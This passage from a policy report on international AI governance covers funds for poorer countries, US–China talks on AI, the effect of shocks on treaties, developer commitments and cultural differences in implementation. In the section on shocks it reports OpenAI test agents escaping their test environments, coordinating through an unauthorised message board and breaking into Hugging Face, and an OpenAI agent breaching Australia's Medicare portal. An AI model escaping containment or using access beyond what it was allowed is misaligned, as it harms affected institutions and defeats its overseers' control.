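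AI rules could resemble either case. Reporting very large training runs involves a few known companies, as controlling CFC production did. Supervising AI in every hospital, school and bank is closer to disease surveillance, and governments should expect it to take much longer than the treaty's deadline allows.

### What poorer countries lack and what is on offer

According to *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a Fudan University report, countries in the Global South often have too little infrastructure, high access costs, AI that works badly in local languages and limited ability to govern the technology. Oxford researchers found in 2025 that only 32 countries had specialised AI data centres. A government without such a data centre can't run its own tests on a large model, and its few qualified engineers can earn more at a company or abroad.

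But a poor country can keep some of its promises without an equivalent of the British institute. If it has no large data centre, it can meet the reporting duty by having one official confirm each year that there is still nothing to report. It needs more capacity when chips arrive, as they have in Malaysia and Indonesia, where a small regulator may suddenly be responsible for large foreign-owned data centres. A fund that allocated money according to where chips are located would therefore distribute it differently from one that considered only national income.

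Small regulators could use larger regulators' tests for AI in everyday use, just as many already approve medicines on the basis of another country's assessment. John Higgins, who chairs the International AI Governance Association, similarly suggested in APP's *Can China’s Artificial Intelligence governance experience travel?* that countries could take "ready-made solutions from others that suit them". But borrowed tests have limits, because a foreign laboratory may never check whether a chatbot that is safe in English gives dangerous medical advice in Hausa.

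The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has proposed a Global Fund on AI and in February 2026 set a target of $3 billion for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. The ozone fund's members agreed on $965 million for 2024–2026, so the target is not unrealistic. But the ozone fund assigns each donor a share, while the AI fund would depend on voluntary contributions and would not pay for compliance with any treaty.

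China's offers are more concrete. In July 2026 it announced 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, and cooperation centres with regional groups including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. It is also deploying an AI system that warns of dangerous weather in 30 countries. The training averages 1,000 places a year, which is seven or eight for each of the 134 members of the G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN. That is enough to train a few officials in each country, if officials get the places.

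### Does capacity-building only spread the technology?

These programmes may increase the use of AI while doing little for its oversight. China's own examples offer some evidence for this. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Advancing global AI governance through joint endeavors* (2025) lists medical imaging, power-grid inspection in Brazil, a monitoring system for a free trade zone in Djibouti, and Malaysian infrastructure built on Huawei chips. It also mentions a workshop in Shanghai for nearly 40 countries, but gives no example of a regulator that can now investigate a company. The weather system may save many lives without anyone learning to audit an AI model. The UN proposal similarly emphasises skills, data and computing power.

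The ozone fund largely avoided the problem because it paid factories to stop using the chemicals the treaty restricted. An AI fund that buys chips pays for more of what the rules are meant to control. Suppose the UN fund raised its $3 billion and spent $1 billion on chips at $30,000 each. If all 33,000 chips were in one place, they could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about three months. If they were divided equally among 50 countries, each country would need about 12 years to complete the same run. The risk that the fund helps somebody train a frontier model therefore depends mostly on whether it concentrates its chips, and a condition in each grant could prevent such concentration.

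Oversight also requires some spread of the technology. A regulator needs computing power to test a model, and officials who have never worked with AI will struggle to question a company that sells it. Poorer governments may not join unless they get something they want, and most want AI to benefit their hospitals and schools before they want inspectors. Yao accepts part of the objection, arguing that buying equipment and running short courses is not enough and that cooperation should also provide tools for evaluating safety.

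The objection is therefore strongest against programmes that never mention a regulator. A fund could answer it by reserving part of each grant for a regulator's salaries and test equipment, and by paying in instalments as the ozone fund does. Outside reviewers would need to check what the regulator had done with the money, such as investigating complaints or having products withdrawn, because a government can pass a model law and never apply it. They would also need to check how the regulator used its new powers, since an official who can read a company's logs can use them to find the government's critics. They should also count how many trained officials still work for the regulator two years later, because AI companies will be offering them jobs.

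## Winning and keeping the support of governments and companies

Governments have to agree to an inspectorate, a capacity fund or a reporting duty before it can exist, and each government needs enough support at home to agree. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which negotiators bargain with each other while satisfying the groups at home that could block the result, such as legislators, ministries, companies and the armed forces. Putnam called the set of agreements that would win approval at home a country's "win-set". A deal is possible only if the countries' win-sets overlap.

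Suppose the United States and China are negotiating how many days a year inspectors may spend in each other's largest data centres. Neither government would trust the results if inspectors had too few days, but companies would fear for their secrets if inspectors had too many. The American government could win support at home for anything from 20 to 60 days, and the Chinese government for anything from 10 to 30, so they could agree on any number from 20 to 30. If the US Senate then insists on at least 28, American negotiators can use this to push China towards the top of its range. But if the Senate insists on at least 35, there is no deal, even if both presidents want one.

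The size of a win-set depends partly on the rules for approval. If all 100 US senators vote, 34 can block a treaty. A president can avoid the vote by making a political promise instead, but a later president can easily drop it. In China, the Communist Party leadership settles such questions in private. So if a Chinese negotiator says a proposal would never pass in Beijing, an American counterpart can't easily tell whether that is a real limit or a bargaining tactic.

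### The American and Chinese cases

The United States has opposed UN-led AI governance since at least September 2025, when it spoke against the new Global Dialogue the day before its launch, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that AI could not lead to a better future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports. At the UN Security Council in September, he appealed to democracy, saying that American legislators would regulate for Americans and that other countries should do the same for their own people.

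MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports that Kratsios listed steps the United States was already taking, including testing new models with developers and coordinating fixes for software flaws. President Trump had told the General Assembly a day earlier that the United States led China "by a lot" and that whoever won the AI race would win overall. On that view, a global regulator would mainly restrain the United States.

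The US administration does accept some cooperation. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, saw possible benefits in working with other countries on particular threats. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) describes Helberg's alternative to global rules, "innovation sovereignty", in which market economies form partnerships instead of each trying to build a complete supply chain. In November nine countries, including Britain, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, joined the United States in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains.

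China argues that every country should help write the rules for a technology that affects them all. In the July appeal for a consensus-based framework, Xi also wanted an important role for the UN and opposed placing one country's security above that of others, according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that rival technology blocs would hold back smaller nations and produce incompatible technical standards, and that this would itself endanger security. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'* adds that Fu wanted big technology companies to submit to legal regulation and public oversight.

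The American case is strongest on accountability. Voters can remove legislators who regulate badly, but not the staff of a UN agency. A body that needs everyone's consent may also never decide anything, as the members of the Biological Weapons Convention have found. The case is weaker on harm that crosses borders, because when an American company's AI agent breaks into an Australian government website, the people affected have no vote in the United States.

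China's case gives weight to those people. But a framework based on consensus would give every member, including China, a veto, and Xi's principle about security would count against the American chip controls that China wants removed. Each government is making the argument that suits its interests, which is a reason to look for the parts of each argument that the other could accept. At present, these are probably limited to warnings about serious incidents and some sharing of test methods.

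### The EU, the middle powers and the developers

The European Union wants companies everywhere to follow its rules, but it also wants more AI companies of its own. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, defended the AI Act as one set of safety rules in place of 27 national ones, but also promised to cut red tape. France used its presidency of the Security Council to call the September meeting. It argued that AI puts dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise within reach of more people, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

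Middle powers mostly want access to the technology and a say in the rules. According to the Chinese government, the presidents and prime ministers at the launch of WAICO in Shanghai, including those of Kazakhstan and Thailand, said that all countries should share and govern AI. No middle power could stop an American or Chinese training run by itself, but some make parts that the developers need, and any of them can hold up a decision in a forum that works by consensus.

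Frontier developers have asked for more government involvement. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the UN Security Council that the risks now required government action and that companies could not be left to regulate themselves (Swartz, 2026, *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks*). They also said that no single country or company should dominate AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*. This conflicts with the position of their own government, whose president wants the United States to win.

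| Party | What it wants | What it resists | What it can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | To keep its lead, secure supply chains and get warning of serious incidents | A global regulator | A treaty, Security Council action, supplies of chips |
| China | A central UN role, access to technology, help for poorer countries | Chip controls and closed groups of allies | Security Council action, consensus decisions, supplies of minerals |
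| European Union | Wide use of its rules and a larger AI industry of its own | Dependence on foreign services | Access to its market and, through the Netherlands, chipmaking machines |
| Middle powers | Access and a say in the rules | Being cut off | Consensus decisions and, for a few, memory chips or materials |
| Frontier developers | Rules that bind their rivals too | Exposure of their secrets | Access to models, data and expert staff |

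### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI but achieved little. The United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion turned to politics and trade. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that interest in new talks grew in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model publicly.

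Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May, but their governments described it differently from the beginning. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", while China's foreign ministry wanted the two countries to promote both the development and the governance of AI, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*.

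Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the first session in September, as part of the eighth round of trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Including the dialogue in the trade talks helps because they bring senior officials together regularly. But the same people also negotiate over tariffs, so a quarrel about trade could delay a discussion of safety.

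Later that month Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) points out that the two leaders did not reach a formal AI agreement.

The incident channel was still not operating in mid-November. Public statements did not say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, a break-in by an AI system or a market crash. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche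 gives a good reason for having a channel. If American AI agents got into sensitive Chinese systems by themselves, it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that China was not under attack.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and reached their understanding on military AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it does not appear in any written statement from the talks. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) The public knows of it mainly from an interview with Bessent the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he first said humans should take part in "any military decisions" made by AI, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first rule would prohibit a ship's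 automatic defence against missiles, but the second probably would not. The Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) says that AI should remain under human control and does not mention military decisions.

The two sides had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. By early December neither government appeared to have announced a result. Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami this month, their fourth meeting this year. Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao reported on 4 December that Qiu Wenxing, a senior Chinese diplomat in Washington, wants 2027 to be a "year of implementation" for relations in general.

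### Exchange information or negotiate limits?

MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts from the American and Chinese governments to meet regularly and compare how they test for a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. They think these meetings should not be negotiations, and they would leave chip controls, limits on open models and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. The talks would not aim for a treaty or even shared norms, though the two sides might discuss red lines after rebuilding some trust.

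The Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons is their model for what such talks might produce. Each government already wanted humans to control its nuclear weapons, so the two governments only had to negotiate when and how to say so.

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, recommends a similar approach called "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI safer because it considered this necessary for its own security, whatever the other did. Exchanges between the two countries would help both do this better and let each see how seriously the other took a risk. Sheehan does not expect officials to believe each other's promises, but experts who question their counterparts closely can often tell whether those counterparts have worked on a problem.

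The two countries would have to be careful about what they shared, because a test for a dangerous ability can help someone develop that ability. Sheehan suggests sharing a technique if it makes a model much safer and only slightly more capable, for example 25% safer and 2% more capable. Sheehan also opposes offering China more chips in exchange for more safety work, because a government that did the work only as a concession would do it badly.

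Others want the talks to produce commitments. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes for agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, proposes a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on subjects such as cyber operations and stolen models. Gilad Abiri suggests in a Caixin opinion article that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That could be easier than a limit on training, since Bessent already expects the two sides to compare how they test models before release.

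Parallel action is enough only when each country would benefit from taking a precaution alone. Suppose a country loses 3 points by testing whether its models would help with biological weapons, but avoids 5 points of expected harm. It should run the tests whatever its rival does, and the rival can help by explaining how to run them better. Now suppose that a six-month pause in training also avoids 5 points of harm. Each country loses 3 points if both pause, but a country that pauses alone loses 10 because it falls behind. Neither will pause alone, even though both would be better off if they paused together.

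Sheehan's approach suits the tests but not the pause, which would need a negotiated commitment and a way to verify it. Sheehan accepts that parallel action "might well prove insufficient" and treats binding agreements as a bonus. The disagreement with McGuire therefore depends partly on whether the main danger is carelessness, which each country has its own reasons to correct, or the race itself.

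The better argument for modest talks is that they are politically possible now. An exchange of test methods needs no Senate vote and doesn't require either country to slow down. American hawks may support it too, since former officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) say the talks would show Washington more of China's progress and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials may say less in the talks because this reasoning is public. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

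But talks confined to testing would leave out verification work, which IFP recommends for the dialogue and which would not commit either government to a limit.

### Do shocks create political will?

People who expect governments to act only after a disaster often cite Chernobyl. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government admitted it two days later, after monitors in Sweden had detected the radiation. Five months after the explosion, IAEA members adopted two treaties, one on giving early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping countries that suffer them. The treaty on early notice entered into force that October.

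Other factors besides the disaster contributed to this speed. The IAEA had already published non-binding guidelines on both subjects after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, so the negotiators had something to start from. Within weeks of the disaster, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, publicly called for an early warning system. The treaties also required little of governments, with no inspections or penalties. Governments did not agree a treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994, and that treaty depends on countries reviewing each other's reports.

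In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which investigated, found that about 700 agents took part. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed another break-in by an OpenAI agent, at the government's Medicare statistics portal. It had happened in June, but the government did not learn of it until September.

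Politicians noticed. At the General Assembly that month, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier. On the day of the Australian announcement, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The White House had already called in the leading developers in August to discuss how officials would review new models, after what SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) describes as a series of incidents with rogue models. The US and China agreed on their incident channel, and California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack. But almost five months after the break-in, there is still no treaty like those of 1986.

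One reason is that the 2026 incidents did far less harm than Chernobyl, which killed about 30 people within months and spread fallout across Europe. The Australian prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor. Governments also had no agreed guidelines on AI incidents to turn into a treaty. The government with the most control over the company responsible was telling the Security Council that it rejected global governance, whereas the Soviet government supported the new treaties in 1986.

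The timing also shows that American policy began to change before the incidents. In early May, a month after the Mythos announcement and two months before the break-in, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach. Evidence that a model could endanger American computer systems may have mattered more to officials than an accident would have.

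The Chernobyl example is also subject to selection bias, because people remember the disasters that led to treaties. COVID-19 killed millions, but the World Health Organization's members did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025. Even then, they postponed the hardest part, on sharing pathogens and the vaccines made from them.

A shock therefore seems to help most when a modest proposal is ready and the governments that matter can accept it. Officials could draft a treaty on AI incidents before the next one occurs, with a definition of an incident, contact points and a deadline for reporting. They could test the draft against the Medicare breach. If it required a developer to tell its own government within 72 hours, and that government to warn any other affected country within another 24, Australia would have been warned within four days of OpenAI finding the breach. The deadline would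 not help with a breach that the developer had not noticed.

### The developers' calls to slow down

In September Amodei called on developers to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Stokel-Walker (2026) writes in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the idea but did not help work out the details.

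At the end of that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a much weaker agreement with the White House, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which provides for internal controls and independent audits. Duball explains in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the agreement is only "morally binding" and keeps the United States on a path of self-regulation.

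The commitment now has some deadlines. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* also reports that the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January. None of these steps requires a company to slow down, and outsiders may not see what the auditors find, though they will be able to check whether a company has hired one.

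Anthropic has gone further on its own. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, while smaller research continued. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The decision is still better evidence of sincerity than a speech, because the company gave something up.

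There are good reasons to doubt that such calls will lead to much action. As with the Seoul pledges, each developer can wait for the others to act first, and a general slowdown would protect the companies already ahead. Competitors that agreed to limit their work might break American antitrust law, so they would probably need the government's approval. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that the companies had asked governments to act together but had not participated meaningfully in the UN's discussions of AI.

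Even so, the calls could make an agreement easier to approve in the United States. A senator who argues that a treaty would ruin American companies has a weaker case if those companies want it. The companies' support would be more useful if they backed a specific text with a threshold, a date and an inspector, because they could not easily reinterpret it later.

So far the calls have not changed the president's position. In Shenzhen Trump again rejected "any form of globalist regulation", though he said that AI had some bad elements and needed watching. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a report that Trump said both leaders wanted regulations. This is compatible with his rejection of globalist regulation if Trump meant national rules. By contrast, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and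 ban superintelligence.

### Surviving a change of government

A commitment that depends on one leader may not outlast that leader's term. President Biden's reporting rule for large training runs ended within days of the change of government because it was based on an executive order. A law would have been harder to remove, since Congress would have had to repeal it.

A treaty does not guarantee a government's lasting support. The US Senate approved the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed members to fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, in 1993. President Trump withdrew from it in 2020 without asking the Senate, and President Biden did not rejoin. Withdrawal clauses usually require several months' notice, which gives the other members time to react.

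Commitments last longer when domestic groups would lose from ending them. President George H. W. Bush's government signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, a week before leaving office. The Senate approved it four years later under President Clinton, by 74 votes to 26. The American chemical industry supported the treaty, partly because it restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that don't join.

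Similarly, American manufacturers had invested in substitutes for hydrofluorocarbons, a group of chemicals that warm the climate, and wanted the limits in the 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol. In 2020 Congress passed a law phasing the chemicals down, which Trump signed, and in 2022 the Senate approved the amendment under Biden. An AI treaty could create similar support if, for example, companies in member countries could buy chips or sell services on better terms than companies elsewhere.

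An office can also survive if a new government finds its own use for it. Trump's officials renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and have since expanded its testing of models. Romero and Patrick (2026) similarly find in *Retreat, Rebel, Replace, or Reform?* that the second Trump administration's record with international bodies is mixed and varies by subject. A mechanism that does practical work, such as passing on warnings of cyberattacks, probably has a better chance of surviving a change of government than one meant mainly to express shared values.

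China's leaders have to plan for American elections, though they face no competitive elections themselves. A new Congress takes office in January, and Qiu says that Chinese diplomats will meet newly elected members of both parties. American lawmakers are meanwhile trying to pass a law requiring advanced chips approved for export to be able to report their location. Its purpose is to stop smuggling, but future inspectors could use the same feature. Because the requirement would be law, it would not depend on who won the next presidential election.

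## Working with differences in culture, trust and professional practice

Even when a commitment survives a change of government, the officials and engineers who carry it out may do so very differently from one country to another. Observers often attribute such differences to "culture", a word that can cover at least four things. The table illustrates them using the duty to report very large training runs.

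| What differs | How it could change implementation | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Public attitudes to AI | Voters who like AI may see little reason to pay for a regulator | Surveys that ask the same question in every country |
| Trust in institutions | Staff who expect a regulator to leak their names will not report a violation | Surveys, and the number of tips the regulator receives |
| Legal and administrative habits | Officials may fine a company for a late report, or telephone and ask for it | Case files showing how long each case took and how it ended |
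| Engineers' working norms | An engineer may report a doubtful run as a matter of routine, or wait until someone asks | Anonymous staff surveys, and audits that compare computer logs with reports |

A country's legal habits can be mistaken for weak enforcement. Japan's 2025 law on AI has no fines and relies on companies to cooperate with official guidance. It would be fairer to evaluate Japan by how many missing reports arrived after an official asked for them than by the number of fines, which would make it look as if Japan did nothing. American companies are more likely than Japanese ones to go to court, so an American regulator would need more lawyers to do the same job.

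Engineers' working norms may not follow national borders. Two developers in San Francisco can have quite different habits, and a national survey would not show the difference.

### What surveys of trust measure

For KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), researchers at the University of Melbourne surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. They worked independently, though KPMG, which sells advice on AI, helped pay for the study. Of those surveyed, 46% were willing to trust AI systems. The share was 39% in advanced economies and 57% in emerging ones.

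About 70% of respondents thought AI needed regulation, and only 43% considered the existing rules adequate. Jersey Finance's *Global Study* describes this result as a public mandate for national and international regulation. But 83% also expected AI to bring a wide range of benefits, so at least 53% must have both wanted regulation and expected benefits. Politicians therefore can't assume that people who are hopeful about AI oppose rules for it. But the mandate is vague. Someone who wants regulation may still object to foreign inspectors, or to waiting six months longer for a new model.

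The public relations company Edelman measures trust in institutions, including governments and businesses. Edelman (2026) surveyed 33,938 people in 28 countries in October and November 2025, with about 1,200 in each country, which gives each country's results a margin of error of roughly three percentage points. Edelman reports a year-to-year change as significant only if it passes a strict statistical test, which for a single country takes a shift of about five points. Smaller shifts are therefore weak evidence that trust in a country has changed.

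Edelman's survey a year earlier found that 72% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. These figures don't measure how well either country would apply a treaty, because trusting a chatbot is different from trusting an official to protect a whistleblower. Some Chinese respondents may also have been reluctant to criticise a technology that their government promotes. Edelman surveys people online, so its respondents in poorer countries are probably richer and better educated than most people there. For an AI mechanism, it would be more useful to ask engineers whom they would tell about an unreported training run, and what they think would happen to them afterwards.

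### Diplomats' parking tickets

*Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) examines how officials behave when nobody can punish them. It uses New York City's records to count unpaid parking tickets for UN diplomats from 149 countries between November 1997 and November 2005. Diplomatic immunity used to let all of these diplomats ignore the tickets. They did similar jobs, mostly in the same part of Manhattan. By the end of 2002 they owed more than $18 million on over 150,000 tickets.

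Fisman and Miguel compared the number of parking tickets given to each country's UN diplomats with an index of corruption in their home country, based mostly on the opinions of experts and investors. After adjusting for the size of each mission, they found that a drop in corruption as large as the gap between Nigeria and Norway was associated with about 80% fewer tickets. The association remained after they accounted for national income, and it also held for tickets issued at night and far from the UN, which were unlikely to be work-related.

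In October 2002 the State Department allowed the city to remove the diplomatic plates from cars with three or more unpaid tickets. Unpaid tickets fell by about 98%, from an average of 196 per country each year to about four. Total tickets, including paid ones, also fell by well over 90%, so most diplomats had not just started paying.

| Country | Corruption index, 1998 (higher is worse) | Unpaid tickets per diplomat per year, before | After |
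|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | −1.07 | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 0.25 | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Nigeria | 1.01 | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | −1.00 | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| China | 0.14 | 9.6 | 0.07 |
| Colombia | 0.61 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Norway | −2.35 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Home-country norms mattered on average, since a purely selfish driver from any country would have parked illegally before 2002. But they are a poor guide to how diplomats from any one country will behave. The simple correlation between the corruption index and tickets per diplomat was only 0.18, and Colombia, with a worse score than Egypt, had no unpaid tickets. Enforcement had a much larger effect. Diplomats from more corrupt countries still tended to collect more tickets after it began, but the numbers were so small that the difference hardly mattered.

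Diplomats also broke the rules more often the longer they stayed in New York, and the proportional increase was steepest among those from countries with little corruption. Their good habits seem to have weakened once they saw others go unpunished for breaking the rules. A careful AI developer might also become less careful if its competitors filed false reports without consequence.

States may not respond to penalties as quickly as the diplomats did. The diplomats gained only a shorter walk by parking illegally, whereas a government that hides a training run may expect a military advantage and has to consult ministries and generals. Traffic police could also see an illegally parked car from the pavement. The city controlled the diplomats' plates and had little to lose by punishing a diplomat, so it could make punishment far more likely without persuading any other government. No AI authority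 has comparable power over the United States or China.

Fisman and Miguel also had no comparison group of diplomats who kept their immunity. Tickets had already dropped after the September 2001 attacks, though far less than they did a year later. They could not tell whether the crackdown changed the diplomats' values or only their parking behaviour.

### How norms spread and change on the way

A mechanism that could rely on norms would need fewer inspectors. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour and describes a life cycle with three stages. First, campaigners called "norm entrepreneurs" persuade some governments to adopt a new standard. If enough governments do, the norm "cascades", as others adopt it to gain approval or avoid looking like outsiders. Finally, people internalise the norm and stop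 discussing whether to follow it.

Women's suffrage is one of their main examples. Campaigners met at Seneca Falls in New York State in 1848, and by 1930 20 countries had given women the vote, all under strong pressure from women's movements at home. About 48 more followed in the next 20 years, some without any such pressure. The campaign against landmines moved much faster. About 60 states supported a ban by May 1997, and more than 120 had signed the treaty by the end of that year.

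Finnemore and Sikkink suggest from cases like these that a cascade rarely begins before about a third of all states, now about 65 countries, have adopted a norm. They admit that nobody has explained why the tipping point should be there, and they do not offer it as a forecast. Many norms never reach it. Some campaigners for women's suffrage also wanted to ban alcohol, for example, and that campaign failed to spread.

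Which states adopt a norm also matters more than how many do. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state. The landmine ban spread without the United States and could still protect civilians in the countries that joined. A norm against secret frontier training would achieve little if the only states that adopted it were 65 without frontier developers.

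One sign that a norm exists is that those who break it feel they have to explain themselves. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of the American government's careful justifications for keeping landmines in Korea. AI developers have at least one such norm, which is to publish safety documentation when they release a model. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without it in March 2025, the company explained that the release was experimental, although no law required an explanation. It published a report some weeks later.

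Professions can spread a norm from one country to another, because training teaches people what to value as well as what to do. An AI governance mechanism could pay for engineers from different countries to train together as inspectors, although their employers would still decide whether they could act on what they had learned.

The life cycle explains less about what happens to a norm once it reaches a country. In *Human Rights and Gender Violence* (2006), the American anthropologist Sally Engle Merry studied how UN rules on violence against women took effect in several countries in Asia and the Pacific. She found that this happened through intermediaries, such as local activists and lawyers, who understood both the UN's language and their neighbours' concerns. They presented the rules in familiar terms and attached them to institutions that people already used, a process Merry called "vernacularisation".

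Misreading a local institution can set the work back. In Fiji, families use a ceremony of apology called *bulubulu* to settle disputes. A UN committee condemned the custom because some men had used it to escape prosecution for rape. This offended Fijian officials, who regarded the ceremony as essential to village life. Merry argued that the committee should have objected to its use in rape cases, which many Fijians also opposed, rather than to the custom itself.

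Merry also argued that a rule that sounds foreign may win little support, while one that fits perfectly with local practice may not change anything. *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (2025) criticises AI ethics for treating cultures as fixed, and argues that values become clearer when people from different cultures dispute them. Under the reporting duty, each country could therefore choose its own forms, offices and style of enforcement, but all countries would have to count operations in the same way so that their reports could be compared.

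### "Safety", "security" and "human rights"

Some disputes begin with a word that is hard to translate. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a translator has to guess which one a speaker means. English speakers use the two words to signal different priorities. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, but the two names can look identical in Chinese. The new name was meant to emphasise crime and national security, and Britain said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

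Safety tests in China and the United States also focus on different risks. A 2024 Chinese technical document on the *anquan* (safety or security) of generative AI lists 31 kinds of risk that companies should check their models for. These include discrimination and the infringement of other people's rights, as well as content that violates "core socialist values". American developers' frontier safety tests concentrate on dangers such as help with biological weapons. The two sides could truthfully tell each other that a model had passed their safety tests and still learn almost nothing. An agreement would therefore do better to specify the test, the questions and the pass mark than to require that models be "safe".

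The phrase "human rights" causes a different problem, because governments can agree on it while disagreeing about what it requires. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution that AI should respect human rights, and China was among its more than 120 co-sponsors. But the Council of Europe's convention also connects AI to democracy and the rule of law, whereas the Chinese government gives special weight to a right to development. Police in China have used AI to track members of the Uyghur minority, and a clearer translation would not settle whether human rights permit this.

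ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020) argue in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* that people usually underestimate how much misunderstanding, relative to deep disagreement, undermines trust between East Asia and the West. Their paper grew out of a workshop with scholars from Britain, China and Japan.

Western writers often assume that China cares little about privacy, but the Chinese government banned 100 apps for breaking data privacy rules in November 2019. Chinese writers often treat the United States as typical of the West and overlook Europe's stricter privacy laws. Western accounts of China's social credit system have also described a single score for all 1.4 billion citizens, when it was a collection of separate schemes, many run by banks or local governments. These misunderstandings arise partly because few Western researchers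 read Chinese, although Chinese researchers usually read English.

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues add that people can agree on a practical rule without agreeing on the reasons for it. For example, a Buddhist and a Western liberal may both support human rights while holding very different views about the importance of the individual. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong objects that rules agreed this way may be too "thin", with no real moral content. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that a rule with several independent justifications should be stronger, provided that each group sincerely accepts its own.

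The reply works well for narrow rules. American and Chinese officials could both want to hear about an escaped AI agent within 72 hours, one for public accountability and the other for social stability. It works less well where people's reasons for supporting a rule determine how they interpret it. The paper's example, the treaty banning nuclear weapons, is also weak support, since no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

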